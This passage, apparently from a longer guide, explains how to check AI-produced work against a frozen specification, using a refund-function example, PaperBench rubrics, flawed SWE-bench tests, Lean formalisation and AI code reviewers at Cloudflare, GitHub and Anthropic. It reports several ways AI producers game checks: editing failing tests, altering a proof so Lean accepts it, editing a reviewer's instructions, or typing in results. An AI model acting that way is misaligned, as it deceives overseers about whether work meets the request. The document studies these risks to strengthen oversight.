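Work can also drift from the specification by adding to it, as in the Astropy case, where the producer wrote code for a situation that wasn't in the request.

### Checking one requirement at a time

To catch drift, a workflow can check the work against the request itself:

1. **Freeze the request.** Save its wording before the producer starts, in a place that neither the producer nor the critics can edit.
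2. **Split it into requirements that can pass or fail separately.** R4 contains two, since the function must reject an unknown order and must also change nothing. A function that creates an empty customer record before it rejects the order meets only half of R4.
3. **Collect evidence for each requirement.** This can be a test result, a log entry or a line of code, but the producer's statement that it has met the requirement doesn't count.
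4. **Give a verdict of met, unmet or cannot tell.** "Cannot tell" holds up the work just as "unmet" does, but the remedy is more evidence or a clearer requirement, not a change to the code.
5. **List whatever nobody asked for.** Here the checker goes through the work and names the requirement that each part serves. Any part that serves none goes on the list.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that applies the first step to mathematics. It turns research papers into proofs that a computer can check. A file separate from the paper gives the system the theorems it has to prove, so anyone can compare the finished theorems with that file. The system proved all seven target theorems from two papers, along with the many smaller results they needed.

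Suppose the first draft of the refund function also emails the customer after each refund. The completed check might then look like this.

| Requirement | Producer's own test | Separate evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Refund only within 30 days of payment | Pays on day 10, refuses on day 40 | Refuses a request from day 29 that staff handle on day 32; the wording of R1 fits either result | Cannot tell |
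| R2. Never refund more than the customer paid, counting earlier partial refunds | Refuses $120 on a $100 order | Pays $60 twice on a $100 order | **Unmet** |
| R3. Log every refund | Finds a log entry after one refund | Every refund goes through the payment module, which logs it | Met |
| R4. Reject unknown orders and change nothing | Gets a refusal for an unknown order | The only file that calls the function rejects unknown orders first; the shop's records are the same before and after | Met |
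| Not requested | None | Emails the customer after each refund | Remove, or ask the approver |

The producer's tests all pass, yet only two of the four requirements have a verdict of "met". The evidence for R3 and R4 comes from other files, so a checker who could open only the refund function should have answered "cannot tell" for both. Customers may welcome the email, but nobody has agreed on its wording or asked whether they want it.

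After a revision, the whole table needs filling in again, including the rows that passed.

### Four ways to write a requirement

How reliable the check is depends partly on the form of the requirement. R2 could take any of these forms.

| Form | R2 in this form | What checks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Never refund more than the customer paid, counting earlier partial refunds" | A person or an LLM | Readers can interpret it differently |
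| Rubric | Several pass-or-fail items, one of them "refuses a second refund that takes the total above the payment" | A person or an LLM, item by item | An item may be missing |
| Acceptance test | Pay $100, refund $60 twice, expect the second refund to fail | A computer | It covers only the cases someone wrote down |
| Formal statement | For every order, the sum of refunds is at most the amount paid | A proof checker | The statement may not mean what its author intended |

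Checks lower in the table take less judgment to carry out, but translating the request into a form they can use takes more. Mistakes in that translation are also harder to notice, because a computer will pass work that meets the rule even if the rule is wrong.

### Written rules at Cloudflare

Prose can be precise enough for software to track each requirement separately. Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* describes the Cloudflare Codex, more than 60 documents that set out how the company's engineers should build software. The documents use SHOULD for recommendations and MUST for obligations, such as documenting the format of requests and responses in a standard way.

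At Cloudflare, an AI agent extracts short statements of requirements from a document into a structured list. It gives each one an identifier that stays the same when someone updates the document, so the company can track a requirement across systems and record exceptions to it. Cloudflare's AI code reviewer works from the short statements and opens the full document only when it needs more context.

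A new document starts as *approved*, when the reviewer's findings about it are only advice. Cloudflare later promotes some documents to *enforced*. If a change then fails to meet a MUST in the document, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the change, depending on severity. The delay gives teams time to adapt to the rule.

The reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, about 7%. The article's introduction describes these 16,000 as blocked merges, but its detailed account says only that the reviewer withheld approval, which is a weaker claim. Reimann doesn't report how many of the 230,000 violations were real, so the counts show how much Cloudflare uses the system but not how accurate it is.

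Cloudflare has started to move rules out of the AI review when a program can check them mechanically. Its TypeScript rules now come with a *linter*, a tool that scans code for fixed patterns and reports problems in milliseconds.

Rules like these apply to every change and can't replace the request for a particular change. The refund function could follow all of Cloudflare's standards and still pay out $120.

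### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge scores separately. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses unusually detailed rubrics to test whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each rubric is a tree. The researchers started with a broad outcome, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and kept dividing it until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 pass-or-fail items, or about 416 per paper. One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks.

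The rubric also specifies in advance what evidence counts for each item. The judge reads the source code to decide whether the agent's implementation is correct. It decides whether the results match the paper's by reading the run's log and output files without seeing the source code, so convincing code can't earn credit for a result that is missing from those files. Before grading, the system copies the agent's work to a fresh machine and runs it there, which helps expose any results that the agent typed in instead of computing.

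Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version in which the judge only reads the code. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so the code-only score accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the full score. Code that appears to implement a requirement is therefore weak evidence that the requirement is met.

Agents don't see the rubric, because they might otherwise focus on its items and neglect the paper. In ordinary work the producer needs to know the requirements, but a workflow can still hide the tests and the exact scoring items.

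Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so the researchers used an LLM judge that cost about $66 per attempt. The best version of the judge reached an F1 of 0.83 against human grades. Another model with almost the same F1 was right on 84% of items, and at that rate a judge would get about 65 of 416 items wrong. Many of those errors cancel out in an overall score unless the judge is biased in one direction, but an error on a single requirement still matters if that requirement decides whether the shop loses money.

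PaperBench's scoring has a similar problem when used to decide whether to accept work. Each parent item gets the weighted average of the scores below it, which is sensible for measuring partial progress. But if R1 to R4 had equal weight and the function failed only R2, it would still score 75%. A rubric for accepting work has to mark which items the work must pass, whatever its total score.

The scoring also works only if passing every lower item means passing the one above. If the only item under R2 were "refuses a refund larger than the order", the draft would get full marks.

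Few teams can spend weeks on a rubric, but the AI company Cognition also used experts for FrontierCode, a benchmark it published in June 2026. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours building its tasks, and their rubrics cover damage to existing features as well as the requested behaviour.

An LLM can draft a rubric in minutes. Cloudflare's agent does something close to this when it extracts statements, but it starts from documents that people have written and approved. Generating a rubric from a short request is riskier. If the model misreads R2, it writes the misreading into the rubric, and every later check tests for the wrong thing. A person can catch such errors by reading the generated items before work starts, which takes little effort, particularly when there are only a few.

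### When tests replace the request

Programming tasks sometimes use tests as the specification because tests need no judge, but the tests may not match the request. OpenAI audited two sets of such tasks and found many tests that didn't.

In SWE-bench Verified, the hidden tests come from the original fix, and the model sees only a description of the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the problems:

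- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other flaws.

OpenAI chose these problems for the audit because a strong model kept failing them, so the share of flawed problems is probably lower across all 500. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the full set is flawed.

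One problem asked for a diagram tool to read the type hints in Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another problem came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but its description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

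Passing the tests can also be misleading. The tests for a task from Django, a web framework, require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from Django's release notes, which it had learned about in training, and this let its solution match the tests. A model that relied only on the description would have had to guess.

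OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its later audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the set). In a separate review, five engineers labeled each flagged task, and their labels identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

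Some of those tasks had misleading descriptions, and others had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers identified low coverage as the most common issue in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews, and it means the agents were more lenient than people about the weakness that lets the refund draft through. The true share may be higher still, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tests that pass too easily produce few of those.

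These audits also weaken some of the evidence for AI review. Qiu and Gill's scheme gained 3.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, and Mei and colleagues tested Opera on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Comparisons between methods are less affected than absolute scores because every method faced the same tests. Still, a method could gain a small lead by guessing more of the unstated requirements that the tests check.

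Work can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. In METR's study, maintainers turned down some AI-written changes because they broke other code or ignored the project's standards. People who report bugs rarely mention either requirement, because the project's developers take both for granted. Written rules like Cloudflare's would let a critic check some such requirements.

The agents in that study had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't claim they were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The four maintainers also came from just three projects and couldn't run the projects' automated checks.

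One of METR's results appears to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but both can be right. The maintainers also reviewed changes that had *failed* the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a change they would have merged. However, OpenAI had selected problems that were likely to have flawed tests, and METR's maintainers could refuse a correct change because of its style.

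### Tests that the producer writes

A producer that writes its own tests tends to test the code it has written, as people do. OpenAI notes that the tests developers submit with a change can be too strict because they are meant to validate that change, not every possible solution. Adding more tests like the $120 one won't help if they all compare a single refund with the price.

The producer may also be able to edit a failing test until it passes. The tests that decide acceptance should therefore come from a separate session, and the producer shouldn't have permission to change them.

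A checker can also check the tests through *mutation testing*, which means deliberately breaking the program and seeing whether any test fails. For example, to find out whether a set of tests covers R2, a checker can remove the code that counts earlier refunds. If every test still passes, the set doesn't cover R2. The producer's tests fail this check immediately because its draft never had that code.

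### Formal statements

A test covers one case, but a formal statement can cover every possible order. *Lean* is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. Given a formal description of the refund function, someone could use Lean to prove that total refunds never exceed the payment.

Now suppose that person writes R2 as "no single refund exceeds the price of the order". The draft obeys this rule, so Lean will accept a correct proof of it, but the shop will still pay $120. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, explains that a proof checker compares a proof with the encoded statement and doesn't establish that the encoding matches the original meaning.

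Specialists quite often get formal statements of mathematical problems wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a collection of such problems written in Lean. The collection's maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not capture the intended problem. The AI systems they regularly run on the collection sometimes solve a problem and sometimes show that its statement needs revising.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from a test of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research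 data and warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but is concerned about those without a Lean version, which are the majority.

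Lean would reject a formal proof that depended on a sign error, but someone still has to compare the formal statement with the problem, and the formal proof with the written one. Ideally, these comparisons wouldn't depend on the model that wrote the proofs, because a model that misunderstood the problem could make the same mistake in the written and formal versions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that, for an earlier release, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean.

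### When the formal proof is a different proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a translation can hide an error in the written work. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted.

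The Lean proof is correct, but the written proof is still wrong. Success was measured by whether Lean accepted the proof, and the model achieved this by changing the argument it was supposed to translate. In the same way, a producer can satisfy its critics by changing what the work does.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. At one point the paper claims a bound on a function that uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean result needs five. The Lean version therefore proves a weaker result, by a different calculation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to compare this part of the paper with the code, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes, although they had told it which lemma to examine.

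They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem but differs from the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. How serious the mismatch is depends on the purpose of the request. If someone only wants to know whether the theorem is true, the Lean proof can settle that, provided its final statement is faithful. If other mathematicians are to read and build on the paper, they still need to check it.

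Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can always solve. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts, but a mathematician can still check whether a particular statement has the intended meaning.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) lists what an outside check of the Navier-Stokes proof would involve: compiling the code in a clean environment, auditing the libraries and axioms it relies on, and confirming that the formal statements match the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute posed it. Software can do most of the first two tasks. The third is the check against the original specification, and it needs someone who understands the problem. By 20 September, nearly two weeks after the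 announcement, there was no public report that anyone outside OpenAI had completed all three.

### Unclear or mistaken specifications

Sometimes the fault is in the request. *Formal Conjectures* distinguishes errors by where they arise, and the same distinctions are useful for software:

- **The request is clear, but the check misstates it.** A test for R2 that tries only one refund is an example. The remedy is to correct the test.
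- **The request leaves something out.** R1 doesn't specify whether the date of the request or the date of the refund counts.
- **The request isn't what its author meant.** R1 counts 30 days from payment. A customer who orders an item in advance and receives it after 40 days can therefore never get a refund, which the shop may not have intended.

In the last case, a function that refuses the refund meets R1, and the checker should record it as met. A critic that notices the problem should still report it as a question about the specification, separately from findings about the code.

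The critic should not simply change R1 to "within 30 days of delivery". If it did, the producer would build the new rule and the judge would mark it as met. Later critics would also check the work against the new rule, so they could not detect the change. The approver would see a good result without learning that the refund policy had changed, even though the shop may have had a reason to count from payment, such as a time limit set by its card company.

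It takes less work to raise such questions before the producer starts. Cloudflare uses a separate AI reviewer for design documents, and since May 2026 it has reviewed almost 600, many of them more than once. Reimann reports that it rated 6% of its findings as critical, 65% as major and 29% as minor. The reviewer leaves a note on the document with a link to its findings, and the engineers decide what to do. There are no figures on how often they changed the design as a result.

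Starace and colleagues dealt with unclear passages by adding a separate sheet of clarifications from each paper's authors. A shop could do the same with R1, keeping the original wording and adding the approver's dated answer below it. Asking what a passage means can also improve the original. For example, several attempts to formalize the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 978 led to a more precise version of the problem.

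Changing a requirement is more suspect when the work has just failed it. A mathematician can often rescue a failed proof by adding a hypothesis, which is legitimate as long as readers can see that the theorem now claims less. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI has said it will publish corrections to its manuscripts as new versions and keep the old ones public, so readers can compare them. Software requirements need a similar record. If the approver decides that R1 should count from the date of the customer's request, the old verdict and tests for R1 no longer apply. The function would also need a new input, because the draft uses only the date staff handle the refund.

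## Where human approval remains necessary

Only the shop can decide whether R1 counts from the date of the customer's request. In most other cases, the need for human approval is less clear. If every test passes and the judge has no findings left, a person's approval may add a lot or nothing.

People usually give three reasons for keeping human approval. A person may catch faults that AI reviewers miss, someone has to answer for the result, and some choices depend on what people want. Only the first reason gets weaker as AI reviewers improve.

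### Catching what AI reviewers miss

Cloudflare doesn't consider its AI reviewers a replacement for human code review. The reviewers see a change and the code around it, but not the full history of why engineers designed the system as they did. They can point out that a change alters an interface, but they can't confirm that every program that uses the interface still works. They also struggle with bugs that appear only when events happen in a particular order. An engineer who has worked on the system for years can often supply the history and name the affected programs.

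In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms.

Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part 3.4% of the time, and a human and an AI did so 5.1% of the time. For two AI reviewers, the rate was 20.9%. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI therefore loses little variety, but replacing everyone loses a lot. AI reviewers also made criticisms that no person made, and 81.8% of those were correct.

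The AAAI-26 conference on AI added AI-written reviews to its usual process. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. The survey measured respondents' opinions and did not count missed faults.

People miss errors too. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken login for a live service. Its AI reviewer flagged the change as critical, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. A human reviewer is most useful when they know something the AI reviewers don't, and much less useful when they only read the same files in less time.

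### Answering for the result

If the refund function pays out too much, the shop can't recover the money from a language model, but it can ask the person who approved the function what they checked and take the job away from them. In some professions, this responsibility comes with a licence. A new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

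A person can be responsible for a result without reading every line. A head of engineering already answers for work their staff do unsupervised, and could likewise answer for a rule that lets AI approve changes to help pages.

A human's approval also protects nobody if that person can't understand the work or has no real power to reject it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over the system. An engineer who must approve 60 changes a day is in much the same position.

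### Choosing what people want

The shop needs to approve how R1 counts the 30 days, no matter how capable the models are. A better model might predict more accurately which reading the shop wants, but the shop would still not have agreed to it.

Fairly few decisions need human approval, though, and people can make many of them in advance. For example, the shop could decide once that the AI may reword error messages without asking. This argument also doesn't require a person to recheck the arithmetic.

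### Four decisions to bring to a person

| Decision | Refund example | Main reason for asking a person |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the specification | Count the 30 days from delivery instead of payment | The shop is changing what it promises customers |
| Taking an irreversible action | Run the new function on 5,000 waiting refunds | The shop may never get overpayments back |
| Settling a conflict that evidence hasn't settled | Critics disagree about whether two requests at the same moment could both pass the check | An engineer may know how the payment system behaves |
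| Accepting a remaining risk | Launch although a rare fault could still cause a double payment | The shop bears the loss |

A workflow should first make these decisions smaller where possible. It can run the function on 10 of the waiting refunds before the other 4,990. A test that sends two requests at once may resolve the critics' disagreement. If nobody can build such a test, someone has to decide whether to wait or accept the risk of launching with the doubt unresolved.

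An AI can estimate how likely the remaining fault is and what it would cost, but it can't decide whether the risk is acceptable. That depends on how much the shop can afford to lose and how badly it needs to launch.

### What GitHub, Anthropic and Cloudflare allow

| Reviewer | Default effect of its review | What people can change |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Comments, plus an assessment of whether the change is ready | Administrators can let its approval count |
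| Anthropic's Code Review | Comments only | A team can build its own check that blocks changes |
| Cloudflare's reviewer | Approves changes with minor findings and blocks those with a critical one | A human reviewer can force an approval |

Until recently, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, could only comment on changes. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), since 1 September it can also give approvals that count towards the number of approvals a change needs. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can turn it on for a whole company or a single project and limit it to certain files. A new edit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

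A company can also require a named team to approve changes to chosen files, using a separate rule described in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026). The shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but require two people from the payments team to approve any change to the refund function.

Once Copilot's approval counts, administrators should require a person to approve changes to the files Copilot does not review and to its review instructions. According to GitHub's documentation, the unreviewed files include `package.json`, which lists the outside software a program uses. Copilot reads its instructions from the version of the project that contains the proposed change. This makes new instructions easy to test, but a producer could also edit the instructions of the reviewer that is about to approve its work. GitHub still advises users to supplement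 Copilot's feedback with a human review.

Anthropic's reviewer never approves a change. According to Anthropic's documentation, its result always appears as neutral in GitHub's list of checks, so by default it can't block a change either. A team that wants serious findings to block a change has to write a check that reads the number of findings at each severity. @IT described a stricter practice in which findings do block changes, but this is not the default. In Anthropic's course for software teams, *AI in the PR review loop*, the technical lead decides when a person must review, and someone responsible for that part of the code must still give approval.

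If Cloudflare's AI reviewer blocks a change, a human reviewer can force an approval by commenting "break glass". Cloudflare built this override for urgent repairs and for times when the AI reviewer has a bug or its model providers have an outage.

Engineers used the override 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of merge requests. This low rate is weak evidence that they agreed with the AI, because most merge requests were probably never blocked. The share of blocked requests that engineers overrode would be more useful, but Cloudflare doesn't publish it. If the system blocked 3,000 requests, for example, engineers overrode nearly one in ten. Some overrides were probably for urgent repairs and didn't reflect disagreement with the findings.

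### A critic that can escalate

Factories have more reason to keep a person as the final approver, because a bad instruction can ruin a part or break a tool. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends corrections to the machining of titanium rotor blades. LLM agents plan the work, and fixed software tools do the calculations.

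A critic checks whether each recommendation is coherent, physically plausible, within safety limits and traceable to its evidence. It can accept the recommendation or send it back with new instructions. If it can't verify the recommendation, it can escalate it to a person, who then has to resolve the open question. A person also reviews every accepted recommendation before anyone uses it on a machine, and decides on trade-offs such as quality against tool life.

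In simulation, the corrections cut the predicted error over most of a blade from around a hundredth of an inch to about a thousandth. This result measures the effect of the recommendations, but not whether the critic escalated the right cases or whether the human review caught anything.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It applies only to *high-risk* AI systems, which include systems for choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article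 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

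California's rule is narrower but closer to an approval requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it *primarily*, a term the law doesn't define, a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

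National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reports an employee for repeated absence. If a person opens the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the report to fire them. A person who only clicked "approve" would have learned nothing about the leave. (This article says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The other one gives 1 July 2027, as does National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.)

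SB 947 doesn't ban automated systems, as ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) points out. Its approval rule also doesn't cover hiring or promotion, which were part of the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025.

Neither law requires a person to approve a program, report or proof just because an AI wrote it. An ordinary shop's refund function is unlikely to count as high-risk. Code for a system that ranks job applicants could be part of a high-risk system, but Article 14 would then require oversight of the finished system in use, not human review of every code change. SB 947 could still affect code review, because a California company that fired a programmer based on an AI reviewer's scores would need someone to corroborate the decision.

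### When a review is worth its cost

Where the law leaves the choice open, a simple calculation can help with the decisions that are about errors. Ask a person if

(chance of an error) × (chance that the person catches it) × (loss if nobody does) > cost of the review

Suppose there is a 2% chance that an error remains after the AI review, and a human review that costs $40 would catch it 60% of the time. The human review then has a 1.2% chance of catching an error, so it is worth its cost if the error would cause a loss of more than $40/0.012, or about $3,300.

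If the refund function overpays by $20 on 200 refunds before anyone notices, the shop loses $4,000, so it should pay $40 for the review. If an automatic limit stops the function after $500 of suspicious refunds, the review is no longer worth that price. Making errors cheaper or easier to reverse can therefore remove the need for human approval.

The threshold depends heavily on the two probabilities.

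| Chance of an error | Chance that the person catches it | Review is worth $40 if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | $667 |
| 2% | 60% | $3,333 |
| 0.2% | 60% | $33,333 |
| 2% | 10% | $20,000 |

The chance of an error is the hardest figure to estimate, because it has to include errors that every AI reviewer missed. A judge's stated confidence, which is often too high, is a poor substitute.

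A careful human audit of a random sample gives a better estimate but takes a lot of work. If people check 300 changes that the AI approved and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which puts the threshold at about $6,700. It could also be 0.01%, which puts it at about $670,000. It is better to estimate the rate separately for each kind of change, because the same 2% average could combine text edits that almost never fail with payment code that fails one time in ten.

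The formula leaves out the harm done when a person rejects good work. It also doesn't apply to choices such as how R1 should count the 30 days.

### What happened when review couldn't keep up

The 60% in the example is an assumption, and a busy reviewer may do much worse. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double merged changes per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month.

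The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a sound change and approve it without comment. But if reviewers had given the extra changes the same attention, they would probably have commented on more changes than before.

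Careful human review at the company didn't get faster. Among merged changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. The company kept up by letting more changes skip this kind of review.

Quality did not fall suddenly by the available measures. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI review may have replaced human review well, or the human reviews may not have been catching many serious faults. The researchers also point out that their measures miss some defects, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, so any damage may take longer to appear.

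The study covered one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, and nobody assigned the tools at random. Still, it shows how a company can keep requiring approval while reviews become less thorough, and wouldn't notice the change if it counted only approvals.

### Automation bias

People can also miss faults because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most students followed it, although their other instruments showed it was wrong.

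Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

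*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test for code review. In it, 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an LLM's review to start from. Those who had the LLM's review mostly looked at the places it pointed to. They reported more low-severity issues but did not report more high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

The contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques removed bugs it had invented but were no more thorough than the AI alone. People seem to be fairly good at rejecting an AI's false alarms and much worse at finding problems it missed. An approver who reads the AI's report first may therefore provide little of the benefit people usually expect from a human check.

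The remedy is to have the approver look at the work, or at least its riskiest part, before they see the AI's verdict. Holding them accountable for the outcome may also help. In a second flight experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to justify their performance or accuracy.

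### Two papers that experts rejected

Experts who know a research question well can still add something that AI reviewers don't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and a separate computing budget to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the results as reviewers.

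The agents did the engineering well, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In one case, the agent tested a few possible signals that a model's input data had changed, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would help. One author called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The AI reviewers had noticed much of this. The agents' own reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never accepted a draft in 15 rounds, and in its last report it raised almost the same objection to that conclusion. The AI reviews were enough to show that the papers were weak, without a human reviewer. However, a more lenient AI reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

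The human experts ranked the faults better than the AI reviewers did. The experts treated the hand-picked examples and unsupported conclusions as fatal, while the AI reviewers listed them among many small problems. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have designed better experiments. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours. An expert who reviewed the work then could have told them to try again, which probably would have helped more than a rejection on the sixth day.

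Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own approach to the same question, which may have made them harsher. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good work or reject everything.

### The case for less routine review

In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that scientific reviewers have long treated polished prose as a sign of careful work, and that AI has made this sign useless. He wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. He also expects AI to eventually both write and review papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it, and thinks the scientific community should plan for that now.

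In software, if people approve half of all changes without comment, those approvals take up time and may give false reassurance. By the cost formula, a person shouldn't read a change that could lose the company only $100 unless errors are very common. That time would be better spent reviewing the refund function.

The main objection to removing human approval is that AI reviewers tend to repeat each other, while people read the work differently. Code review also teaches engineers how the system works. If they stop reading ordinary changes, they may know too little to judge a difficult one. Flat revert rates at one company are weak evidence that human review is unnecessary.

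Both sides can be right if people review fewer changes but review them properly. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, setting targets for how thorough reviews should be, and tracking which code people no longer read. People should also read a random sample of the changes that skip review. Doing so keeps them familiar with the code and is the only way to learn how many errors the AI reviewers let through.

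### What the approver needs

An approver needs a specific question, and "All checks passed. Approve?" isn't one. For the refund function, a better request would be:

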